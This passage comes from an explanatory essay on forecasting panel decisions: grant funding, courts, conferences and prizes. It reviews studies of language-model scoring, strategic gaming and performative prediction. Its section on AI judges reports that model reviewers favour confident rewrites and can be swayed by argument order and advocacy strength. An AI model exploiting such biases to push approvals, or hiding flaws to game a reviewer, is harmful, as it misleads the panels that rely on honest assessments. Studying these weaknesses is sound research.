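Hesselberg and colleagues note that giving the same applications to several real panels, as NeurIPS did with papers, is usually too expensive for funders. But reliability figures allow a rough estimate of the noise ceiling. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the funder supports the 10% of applications with the highest average scores. The best possible forecaster would know the average score that an unlimited number of reviewers would give each application.

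| Reliability of the average score | Precision of a second group of reviewers | Precision of the best possible forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (three NIH reviewers) | 17% | 29% |
| 0.50 (lowest Norwegian funders) | 32% | 47% |
| 0.65 (highest Norwegian funder) | 43% | 57% |

At a reliability of 0.5, even the best possible forecaster would be wrong about more than half its picks and slightly less accurate than one that always said "no". Its precision would still be nearly five times that of random picks.

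Real panels don't always fund the proposals with the highest average scores. Carnes and Pier's results suggest that discussion can make panels differ in ways nobody could foresee from the applications, which would lower the maximum accuracy a model could reach. That maximum is also lower for funders that choose by lottery among the proposals that pass a first review.

### Language models that score proposals

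Grant applications are usually confidential, so there are far fewer tests on them than on conference papers. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) obtained 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The funder required them to work on a secure system without internet access, so they used six small or medium-sized models that were openly available. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each application ten times with differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the scores.

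The model's scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. They correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between pairs of reviewers. Given two applications, the model would have picked the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time.

The model agreed less with the members of the funding panel, who scored only the shortlisted applications. Its correlation with individual members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. The members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, which probably made them agree more with each other. A shortlist also contains fewer weak applications for the model to identify.

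Thelwall and colleagues could not get the panels' final scores, so they could not test whether the model picked the funded proposals. Under the bell-curve calculation, a correlation of 0.26 would put roughly 20% of the model's top tenth in the reviewers' top tenth. If each application had three reviewers, a correlation of 0.24 between them would make their average about as reliable as the one in the table's middle row. About 32% of a second group of reviewers' top tenth would then also be in the first group's, and the best possible predictor would reach about 47%.

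A better model, or one given more of each application, might do better. Gemma 3 27B is far weaker than the best current models, and it read only two sections of each application, without the parts on the team and the budget. But Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found that more text doesn't always help. They tested several models on 142 applications from 1994 for Swedish medical fellowships. The highest correlation with the experts' scores, 0.33, came from Gemma when it read only the titles and summaries. When it read the full text, the correlation fell to 0.24.

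An earlier study of the same Swedish competition found that women needed to be much more productive than men to get comparable scores. The models received no personal information about the applicants, although the applicant's competence was one of the reviewers' three criteria. A forecaster who knew the applicants' sex and publications might have predicted the scores better, partly by reproducing the reviewers' bias.

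### Comparing proposals in pairs

A funder needs to know which proposals are better than the others, so some researchers ask a model to compare two at a time. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, did this with requests for time on three instruments at a US neutron research centre. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of every pair of proposals in each of the past 20 rounds. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to give each proposal a strength, s, chosen to fit the results:

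chance that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A proposal with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Ranking 40 proposals by comparing every pair takes 780 comparisons, which is too many for human reviewers, but a language model could make them for less than four dollars at the price Ding and colleagues report.

The model's ranking typically correlated with the human ranking at about 0.6, though this ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the round. That is much higher than in the UK study, but part of the agreement arises because Ding and colleagues used each ranking to break ties in the other. They don't report precision among the top-ranked proposals. One of the instruments accepted between 20% and 65% of proposals depending on the round, so even random picks would often have been right.

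Ding and colleagues also checked which accepted proposals led to publications. Neither ranking clearly separated the productive proposals from the rest. A model that predicts a panel's choices well may therefore be no better than the panel at finding successful research.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a similar tournament run by a funder of social research. In a test on more than 200 past applications, the AI system identified the funded ones about as well as the general reviewers who draw up the shortlist. This is promising because the reviewers had an advantage. An application they left off the shortlist had little chance of funding, however good it was. But the funder doesn't say how many of the system's top choices were funded. The system also prepared literature reviews for each proposal, which may have revealed the outcome if they covered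 anything published after the decision.

### Screening applications

Some funders want to use models only to remove unsuitable applications before expert review. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 959 proposals to an Indian government programme. A committee had sent 323 of them (34%) on to expert review, so the results concern this early screening, not the final awards.

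The language model selected 244 proposals, of which the committee had chosen 148, a precision of 61%. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 66% for always predicting "no", which gives a skill score of 0.16. It missed more than half of the committee's choices. A simple keyword method did better, missing only 21% of them, with a precision of 69% and a skill score of 0.43.

The committee was checking whether proposals fitted the programme, which favoured research on policy over technology. Keywords are better suited to checking fit than to judging quality. Nagarajappa and colleagues wrote the keyword lists by hand, and if they adjusted them after seeing the committee's decisions, the method would do worse on new proposals. They also told the language model to reject any proposal containing certain phrases, which may be why it missed some of the winners.

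The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain uses AI to screen biomedical proposals. According to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the system flagged 122 of 714 applications in one round as having little chance. Two human reviewers reinstated 46, and the foundation rejected the other 76. Of the 638 that went to specialist review, 34 won funding.

About 5% of all the applications won, so about 95% of randomly placed flags would have been correct. A random set of 76 applications would have contained three or four winners. Nobody knows how many of the 76 rejected applications would have won, because they did not get a full review. To find out, the foundation could send a random sample of flagged applications to specialists without telling them about the flags.

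### Film awards

Prize forecasters often have information that grant forecasters lack. The Golden Globes, the BAFTAs and the Screen Actors Guild awards take place before the Academy Awards, and many of the people who vote in the film industry's own awards also vote for the Oscars. The published results therefore give forecasters an early indication of how Oscar voters will vote.

Statisticians can combine these results with conditional logistic regression, the method in *Predicting competitions by combining conditional logistic regression and subjective Bayes* (2020), which uses the Academy Awards as its case study. The method gives each nominee a score, x, from facts such as earlier awards, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

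chance that nominee i wins = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

Each category has one winner, so precision among the top-ranked is the share of categories in which the forecaster's favourite wins. A forecaster should at least beat the rule of naming whoever won the most relevant earlier award. Random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time with five nominees, is too easy a baseline.

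*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024) tested two versions of ChatGPT on the Academy Awards of March 2022. Their training data officially ended in September 2021, so it probably included early publicity for the films but not coverage of the ceremony or the awards leading up to it. The paper therefore tests whether a model can infer voters' tastes from early publicity. It can't show whether a model adds anything to betting odds, which already reflect the earlier awards by the night of the ceremony.

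As with interest rate decisions, a fair test would compare the model's forecasts with the odds on the same date, and could also check whether combining them predicts better than the odds alone. The test would need more than one Oscars ceremony, because each has about two dozen categories and the same film often wins several.

The noise ceiling is probably much higher for the Oscars than for grants because thousands of people vote. Suppose 52% of eligible voters prefer one of two films, and a random 9,000 of them vote. The more popular film will almost always win. A jury of five drawn at random from the same voters would choose it only about 54% of the time. A wrong Oscar forecast is therefore more likely to come from the forecaster not knowing what voters think than from randomness in the vote.

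### Nobel prizes

The Nobel committees work in secret and keep nominations sealed for 50 years, so forecasters don't know who is under consideration. The analytics company Clarivate publishes a yearly list of researchers it considers possible winners because their work is highly cited, but it doesn't predict when they might win.

This makes a list of candidates look more successful than a forecast. Suppose 60 of the 400 scientists on a list win over the next 20 years. The list's precision over the whole period is 15%, which is impressive given how few scientists ever win. But only three win each year on average, so a scientist picked at random from the list has less than a 1% chance of winning in any particular year. The list identifies the sort of person who wins, which is useful to a university that is hiring but doesn't help much in predicting this year's winner.

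A language model asked to name future Nobel Prize winners may repeat names from the lists of highly cited candidates that journalists report every autumn. To find out whether the model adds anything to citation counts, researchers would have to record its choices before the October announcements and compare them with an equal number of the most cited candidates. Because so few people win each year, the comparison would need many years of prizes.

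## What makes some panels easier to predict than others

Forecasters know almost nothing about what a Nobel committee is considering, whereas the Federal Reserve has often hinted at its next decision. Most panels fall in between. The table ranks the main results by skill score.

| Study and panel | Information used | Accuracy | Baseline | Skill | Noise ceiling | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
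| Kazinnik and Sinclair: Federal Reserve | Economic data, members' profiles, previous statement | 91% | 66% | 0.73 | unknown | 218 meetings |
| Daval and colleagues: FDA, new drugs | Advisory committee's vote | 86% | 63% | 0.63 | unknown | 215 votes |
| Konan and colleagues: ICLR, half of papers accepted | Images of the paper | 68% | 50% | 0.37 | about 80% | under 2,500 papers |
| Stiglitz: US Supreme Court | Case documents and oral argument | 82% | 73% | 0.33 | unknown | 56 cases |
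| Kalven and Zeisel: US criminal juries | The trial judge's own view | 78% | 67% | 0.33 | unknown | 3,576 trials |
| Lera and colleagues: US civil lawsuits | Filings so far | 61% | 45% | 0.29 | unknown | 20,545 cases |
| Raina and colleagues: human rights court, free expression | Facts from the judgment | 82% | 77% | 0.20 | unknown | 22 cases |
| Nagarajappa and colleagues: Indian research programme | Text of the proposal | 72% | 66% | 0.16 | unknown | 959 proposals |
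| Medvedeva and colleagues: human rights court, 2018–2020 | Summary written before the verdict | 67% | 62% | 0.13 | unknown | 1,568 cases |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues: NeurIPS 2021 | A second committee's verdict | 77.0% | 77.3% | −0.01 | about 83% | 882 papers |
| Stiglitz: US Supreme Court | Case documents only | 71% | 73% | −0.07 | unknown | 56 cases |

Small differences in this table mean little. The Supreme Court model predicted five more cases correctly than the baseline, but the sample is so small that its true skill score could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. At the human rights court, GPT-5.4 predicted one more case correctly than the baseline, so one more error would have reduced its score from 0.20 to zero.

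The tests also measure different things. Lera and colleagues count every document as a forecast, so a case with 40 documents has 40 times the weight of a case with one. Long cases are harder to predict, so the model's accuracy would probably be higher if each case counted once. The share of acceptances among the test papers also affects the score. PaperScorer's skill score is 0.37 when half the test papers are acceptances and −0.10 at ICLR's real acceptance rate, with the same model and conference.

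AUC avoids this last problem because it measures only how well a model ranks files with a given outcome above the rest. For civil lawsuits, Lera and colleagues report 0.74 for settlements, 0.79 for plaintiffs' losses and 0.81 for their wins. PaperScorer's AUC is 0.74, and the 2017 models of drug approval scored 0.78 to 0.81, though later ones reached 0.88. Lawsuits, papers and drugs look more alike in AUC than in accuracy.

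### Early signals

The two highest skill scores come from predictors that had hints or advice from inside the decision process. Panels also differ in many other ways, so forecasts of the same panel with and without these early signals are better evidence that the signals make it easier to predict. Adding oral argument raised the skill score for the Supreme Court from −0.07 to 0.33. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, the skill score is −0.10 from the paper alone, 0.41 from the text of the reviews and 0.71 from the reviewers' final scores, although these results come from different models and slightly different sets of papers. No other explanation has evidence of effects this large.

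A forecaster who relies on early signals is partly observing the panel reach its decision. This helps an investor the day before a rate decision, but not someone still deciding whether to appeal or where to submit a paper.

### Stable members and long records

Stable membership, published votes and written reasons are not enough to make a panel predictable. The Supreme Court has all three, but its decisions are not much easier to predict than those of a conference whose anonymous reviewers change every year. Without oral argument, Stiglitz's model does worse than always guessing "reverse". Juries have no stable members and give no reasons, yet the trial judge's view predicts their verdicts as skillfully as Stiglitz's full model predicts the Court's decisions. The comparison is a little unfair to the Court, which picks unusually hard cases.

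Stable membership helps only if the members have sat together long enough to leave a record. The present nine justices had sat together for only two terms before the term Stiglitz used as a test. When he trained the 2002 algorithm on those two terms alone, it predicted 66% of votes and 70% of cases correctly. A slightly simplified version, trained on every term since 2010, got 68% and 72%, even though some of the earlier votes came from justices who had since left. The two versions differed by only one case on verdicts, so this is only a hint that a longer record can help more than an unchanged bench.

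More data doesn't reliably make predictions more accurate. Konan and colleagues found that PaperScorer improved with more training papers, but it did worse on ICLR when trained on 83,000 papers from many conferences than when trained on 25,000 from ICLR itself. Zambrano recounts that at the human rights court, methods like those that reached 79% accuracy in 2016 were consistently less accurate on larger sets of cases. Neural networks later reached 82% on 11,000 cases, but studies with 20,000 cases and more advanced models reported more modest results.

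Little evidence suggests that a panel's written reasons help a model predict its verdicts. The human rights court explains its rulings at length and publishes a guide to them, but GPT-5.4's predictions did not improve when Raina and colleagues had it work from that guide.

Verdicts are easier to predict accurately when a panel usually rules the same way, but the added accuracy doesn't reflect more forecasting skill. Civil lawsuits have the lowest accuracy in the table, 61%, largely because they have three possible outcomes and the lowest baseline. But the skill score for these lawsuits is higher than GPT-5.4's score for the human rights court, where accuracy was 82%.

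### Disagreement within the panel

Disagreement among members makes a verdict hard to predict only when the forecaster can't tell how they will divide. The Supreme Court's 6–3 rulings are easier to predict than its 7–2 rulings because the justices divide in a familiar way. The Fed's July 2026 decision matched expectations despite three dissents.

At a conference or a research funder, the forecaster usually doesn't know who will review a submission. Even if every reviewer had perfectly consistent tastes, the choice of reviewers would still make the verdict partly random. Stable membership probably helps most with this problem, because it lets a forecaster learn how the members disagree.

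The table gives a noise ceiling only for conferences because only they have had two panels decide the same files under equal conditions. Among the courts, the human rights court comes closest. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases first, and *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) notes that the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, sometimes reaches a different result in the same case. But how often this happens would be a poor estimate of noise, because the Grand Chamber takes few cases and already knows how the Chamber ruled.

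### Why panels see the harder cases

Most disputes never reach a panel, and those that do are unusually uncertain. George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the standard explanation in 1984. In their model, two sides go to trial when they disagree about the likely result by more than a settlement would save them:

(plaintiff's estimate of winning − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > costs saved by settling

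Suppose the claim is for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If the plaintiff sees an 80% chance of winning, it expects a trial to net $80,000 minus $15,000, so it does better by accepting any offer above $65,000. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 60%, it expects a trial to cost $60,000 plus $15,000, so it does better by settling for anything under $75,000. They can settle at $70,000. If the defendant thinks the chance is only 40%, it will pay at most $55,000, and they go to trial.

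Both sides in a lawsuit make some error in judging the strength of the case. When the plaintiff's case is overwhelming, even a large error leaves both expecting the plaintiff to win, so they settle. When the case is close, small errors can leave each side confident of winning. Trials therefore come mostly from close cases, and Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of them, whichever side the law favours. If a court adopts a rule that favours plaintiffs, the disputes with an obvious outcome under that rule will settle, and the trials will come from cases that are close under it. The 50% prediction requires both sides to have the same amount at stake and to estimate their chances accurately.

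A court's verdicts can therefore be hard to predict even when the law is clear to nearly everyone who has to follow it, so a low skill score doesn't show that a panel is arbitrary.

Researchers have usually tested the theory with win rates, but a 50% win rate could also come from a mix of certain wins and certain losses. Stiglitz instead used the model's probabilities, which cluster somewhat above 50%. Few cases look like sure losers, and he takes this pattern as broad support for the theory. He attributes the tilt towards reversal to how the justices choose their cases. The average predicted chance of reversal ranged from 54% in criminal procedure to 69% in economic cases. The lower figure may reflect unequal stakes, since a defendant facing prison has reason to pursue even a weak appeal.

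The evidence is weaker than it looks because a model with no information about individual cases would give every one the average chance of reversal, making them all appear close. Stiglitz's model has more information than that, but some of the clustering in its predictions must come from the information it lacks. It also uses the oral argument, which takes place long after most chances to settle. Stiglitz suggests that a better test would be to train a model on information available for all appeals and compare the cases that went to the Supreme Court with those that stopped earlier.

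Lera and colleagues could include cases that settled. They found that predictable lawsuits end early, which fits the theory, but their settlement rates fit it only partly. Settled cases supplied about a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts, more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty, and about a third of those with the least certain forecasts. The theory explains why the share falls at high uncertainty, but not why it is low among the clearest cases, which should settle most readily. Lera and colleagues suggest that many of these are never really contested, because the defendant fails to respond or the judge dismisses a hopeless claim. Part of the pattern also comes from how they measure uncertainty, since a nearly certain forecast is usually of a win or a loss rather than a settlement.

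Selection may also explain why studies disagree about which areas of law are uncertain. Lera and colleagues found injury claims and other torts the easiest to predict. In 1995 the economist Joel Waldfogel inferred from trial and win rates that torts were more uncertain than contract and property cases, but his estimates concerned disputes that went to trial. Both findings can be right if the easily predicted tort cases end before trial.

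Panels differ in how many weak cases they receive. Drug companies seldom apply for approval after a failed trial, so the FDA receives few hopeless applications. Submitting a paper is easy, so conferences receive many weak ones. That probably helps explain why every model Konan and colleagues tested did best on the papers with the lowest ratings.

### Confident forecasts and the uncertain middle

In three of the studies, a minority of forecasts are much more reliable than the rest.

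| Panel | Confident forecasts | Share of all forecasts | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | at least 75% | about a quarter | 100% | about 76% |
| US civil lawsuits | above 90% for a win or loss | about 5% | 95–97% | about 59% |
| ICLR papers | at least 70% | about a third | nearly 80% | just over 60% |

Some of this is true by definition, because a calibrated forecaster who gives a verdict a 50% chance will be right half the time. The table adds the number of files in each group. ICLR provides independent evidence, because PaperScorer did worst on papers that reviewers gave middling ratings, and its forecasts don't use those ratings. Better information didn't help with the most uncertain lawsuits either, where Lera and colleagues' full model did no better than the simple one.

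For anyone using the forecasts, this split between reliable and unreliable ones matters more than average accuracy. Suppose one predictor is right 70% of the time on every kind of file, while another is always right on 40% of files and no better than a coin toss on the rest. Both are 70% accurate overall. If an insurer knew which files were in the 40%, it could safely use the second predictor's forecasts to decide whether to settle or contest them, and send the others to a lawyer. It couldn't be sure of any of the first predictor's forecasts.

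Users can often tell in advance which lawsuits will be uncertain. Basic facts such as the area of law, the types of party and the results of similar cases explained 35% of the variation in uncertainty between documents. But Lera and colleagues note that forecasts help least in the disputes where people most need advice. The benefits may go mainly to companies that bring many routine claims, often against people without lawyers.

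### Language models on general forecasting questions

Forecasting a verdict takes both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the panel. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures the general skill. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. Four of its nine sources are forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The other five are databases, which supply questions such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. When the benchmark began, superforecasters clearly beat the best model.

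By July 2026, AI systems had almost caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ranked systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically tied with superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above them on market questions, which usually concern one-off events and require more judgment than database questions.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old. Good Judgment, which represents the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that they last took part in 2024. Newer contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus still support near-parity, though. In spring 2025, its professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, neither statistically significant. On yes-or-no questions, the type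 closest to most verdicts, the AI team did slightly worse than the professionals in spring 2026, but there were only 63 such questions.

Scores on these benchmarks can't be compared directly with scores on verdicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives Grok 4.20 a Brier score of 0.102, while Stiglitz's model scored 0.16 on Supreme Court cases. The lower score doesn't make Grok the better forecaster, because Brier scores depend partly on how often the predicted events happen. If only 10% of the events in a set happen, someone who always says "10%" will score 0.09.

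The benchmark results suggest that poor forecasting skill is no longer the main obstacle to predicting panels. Most of the models tested on panels are older than today's best, so newer models would probably do somewhat better. But Konan and colleagues found that a version of PaperScorer with 3 billion parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion, and that a newer base model made little difference. Although all of these models are small, the result suggests that missing information or noise in the verdicts is the larger problem.

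Most panels, including those that decide grants and ordinary lawsuits, also lack a market price for a forecaster to start from. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on market questions than the price they were shown, and that none reliably beat it. The Federal Reserve, at the top of the table, is an exception because forecasters have both market prices and long series of economic data.

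## How prediction can be used to win approval

Forecasts are most useful to people who can still change what a panel sees. A researcher with several finished papers can submit the most promising ones. A drug company can wait for more data before it applies, and a plaintiff can sometimes choose the court. Applicants can also keep revising a file and rechecking the forecast until approval looks likely. Lawyers and experienced colleagues have long given this kind of advice, but checking with a model is faster and costs less.

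Revision can improve the work itself or only its chances of approval. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) explains the difference in terms of cause and effect, using the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who learns this and contributes more will become a better engineer if contributing builds skill. But if good engineers just happen to contribute more, the applicant gets a higher score without gaining any skill, and the company sees the same application in both cases.

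Miller and colleagues measure how much improvement a rule encourages:

improvement = average quality after applicants respond to the rule − average quality before

A decision rule encourages improvement if applicants' responses to it raise their actual quality, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Designing a rule that encourages improvement is provably as hard as discovering what causes quality, but the rule doesn't have to reward those causes directly. An exam score is only a sign of knowledge, but an exam still encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to pass. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) shows that a decision-maker who doesn't know which features matter can find out by observing what happens when applicants change them.

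### An example with 1,000 files

Suppose a panel receives 1,000 files, of which 200 are sound and 800 are flawed. It passes 90% of the sound files and 20% of the flawed ones, so it approves 180 sound files and 160 flawed ones, and 53% of the approved files are sound. Now suppose applicants use forecasts of the panel's verdicts to revise their flawed files, without fixing the flaws, until 60% of them pass. Under the same rules, the panel still approves 180 sound files but now approves 480 flawed ones, so only 27% of the approved files are sound.

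The table compares this with two harmless uses of the same forecasts.

| What applicants do | Sound files approved | Flawed files approved | Share of approved files that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit everything unchanged | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Hold back 533 flawed files that would have failed | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Hide the flaws in 320 files that would have failed | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Fix the flaws in those 320 files | 500 | 160 | 76% |

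When applicants hold back hopeless files, the pass rate for the flawed files they submit rises to 60%, but the panel approves the same files as before and has fewer to read. So a rising pass rate doesn't prove gaming. The last two rows each show 660 approvals, so the panel can't tell from its approval rate whether applicants have hidden the flaws or fixed them. To find out, it would have to check how the approved files turn out.

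Gaming can also hurt honest applicants. If the panel has only 340 places and must choose at random among the 660 files that pass in the third row, about 93 sound files will get a place, down from 180.

The 60% is an assumption, but applicants could reach a similar figure without forecasts by resubmitting. If each panel independently had a 20% chance of approving a flawed file, 59% of flawed files would pass at least once in four attempts. Real panels agree more often than this, so a file that fails once is more likely to fail again. With forecasts, an applicant can test and revise the file privately before submitting it.

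### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known account of this problem in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper on British monetary policy first published in 1975. He observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A forecast is a rough guide to the panel's verdict, and the verdict is a rough guide to the quality of the work. If an applicant's revisions raise the forecast but don't impress the panel, the applicant has wasted the effort. If they impress the panel without improving the work, the panel may approve an application it should have rejected.

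*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes several ways a measure can fail, following work by Manheim and Garrabrant. The simplest is that the highest scores are partly luck. Suppose an applicant writes 20 versions of a file, and half of the variation in the forecast scores reflects how the panel would respond and half is error. If both halves follow bell curves, the highest-scoring version will score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, but only about half of that advantage will reflect how the panel would respond. A measure can also fail because heavy revision produces files unlike any the predictor was trained on, so the patterns it learned no longer hold.

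*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines how much damage the errors can do. It treats a measure M as the sum of the goal G and an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, choosing the files with high forecasts does only limited harm. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, then among the top-scoring files, those with higher forecasts would tend to be worse.

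A predictor that is accurate on past submissions may fail on submissions written to score well on it. PaperScorer's 68% accuracy comes from papers whose authors were not trying to raise its score. An author who padded a paper because accepted papers tend to be longer might get a better forecast and still be rejected.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applications. Contestant sees the rule and can change an application at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will change the application whenever doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance at a cost of less than 2. Jury tries to make verdicts match the merits of the original application.

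One example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. The number does help predict success, but once parents know the school uses it, they can fill an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 50 books, and every family would buy up to 30 more to get a place. If the school requires 80 books, only families that started with 50 or more can reach that number, so the school admits the children it wanted. But families that started with 50 to 79 books have to buy books they don't need to get a place they already deserved. The school also has to know how many books families would buy, because requiring 80 won't keep out a family willing to buy 100.

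Hardt and colleagues show that when costs have a simple structure like this, a computer can efficiently learn a rule that is close to the best possible. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it can be hard to find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve.

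Real panels seldom publish an exact rule, but Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its outcomes. A predictor trained on past verdicts learns in this way, and it can pick up habits that the panel's members haven't noticed.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Whoever runs a predictor can retrain it once applicants have adapted to it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied whether retraining solves the problem. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

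A forecast could itself influence a panel. Stiglitz reports that in March 2026 Chief Justice Roberts worried that ruling against a confident algorithmic forecast might take "a great deal of courage". If judges followed such forecasts, the forecasts would become more accurate without any more insight into the cases.

Other forecasts undermine themselves. Suppose an optimistic forecast of a funder's success rate attracts weak applications, so that the actual rate is 40% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 40% would then produce a success rate of 20%, but a forecast of about 27% would come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, recount a proof from the 1950s that such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

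Retraining is a way of searching for a similar balance in a predictor that judges many files. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will settle on a stable predictor if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the files shift when the predictor changes, β is how strongly a shift in the files affects the predictor's training, and γ is how sharply the predictor's errors grow as it moves away from its best settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, five rounds will reduce the distance to at most about 3% of its starting value.

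If applicants respond so strongly that the ratio reaches 1, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, an event always happens when its forecast probability is below 50% and never happens otherwise. Each retraining corrects the last mistake and causes the opposite one, so the forecast swings between 0% and 100% forever.

A stable predictor can still be inaccurate, because stability means only that no other predictor of the same type would do better on the files applicants now submit. If applicants have made weak files look just like strong ones, retraining can't recover the lost accuracy. The proof also relies on mathematical conditions that simple statistical models can meet but large language models generally don't, so it doesn't show that retraining a language model would eventually produce a stable predictor.

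Accurate court forecasts could also make later forecasts less accurate. Stiglitz suggests that if accurate forecasts lead more people to settle, courts will write fewer decisions on which to train the next model. As the forecasts got worse, more disputes might go to trial and produce new decisions. Accuracy could then level off, though perhaps lower than before.

### Evidence from AI judges

Two studies from 2026 tested how much presentation can sway AI judges. *Style over Substance?* used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 ICLR papers in a confident style and in a hesitant one, keeping the scientific content the same. Six models reviewed each version separately. The table shows how often each version got the higher score, and how often only one of the two scored high enough for acceptance.

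| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only hesitant version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

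All six models scored the confident versions higher. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed their verdicts, but only because they scored nearly every paper well above the threshold. Gemini's scores varied a lot between reviews of the same paper, so many of its verdict changes were probably noise.

Most authors would gain less from a confident rewrite than the table suggests. Compared with the original papers, the hesitant versions scored significantly lower with all six models, but the confident versions scored significantly higher with only two. The original papers already had few hedges (words such as "may" and "appears"), about 1.5 per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the hesitant ones 13.6, so the experiment mainly measured the penalty for sounding unsure. Some of that penalty could be reasonable, because authors normally hedge when their evidence is weaker. The researchers'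 checks suggest that the rewriting preserved the content well, but the hesitant versions matched the originals least closely.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested legal argument using 15 appeals from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. Each of the four models argued both sides equally often on average, so its win rate should have been about 50% if the quality of the advocacy made no difference.

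The stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judging model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. These figures would probably be lower in ordinary cases, where the law leaves less room for argument. Courts hear both sides so that good arguments can change judges' minds, so the figures don't necessarily show bad judging. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal substance mattered. Advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real case did slightly better than copies of themselves without one.

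Reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The 58% figure came from a small version of GPT-5, which had seemed the hardest to persuade, but apparently because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. When it read an argument for only one side, it changed its decision 82% of the time.

The models' preferences also differed from people's. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them. Like the models, both ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, though the models consistently found it the least persuasive. An applicant who used an AI judge to choose between arguments might therefore pick one that persuades the AI more than it would a human court.

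### Human panels and the choice of court

There is less evidence on human panels. *Style over Substance?* cites a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, who found preliminary signs that reviewers shown only abstracts rate the same research lower when its English seems non-native. In a simulated peer review, Sayegh and colleagues found a modest link between writing style and reviewers' recommendations. A study of the medical journal *Stroke* found lower acceptance rates for papers from non-English-speaking countries after adjusting for other differences, but it couldn't rule out differences in the research itself.

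These results suggest that presentation can affect human verdicts, but human and AI reviewers may respond to different things. The AI reviewers in *Style over Substance?* responded to confidence but did not consistently favor native or non-native English.

Litigants can also try to choose who judges them. In many US appeals courts, three judges hear each case, and the parties learn which three only shortly before the argument. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC began naming the judges earlier. Stiglitz reports that Harry Edwards, a judge on that court, said some parties might settle "to avoid certain panels", which would reduce the court's workload. This shows what the court expected, but not how many litigants settled for that reason. Edwards disputed that the choice of judges affected the outcome.

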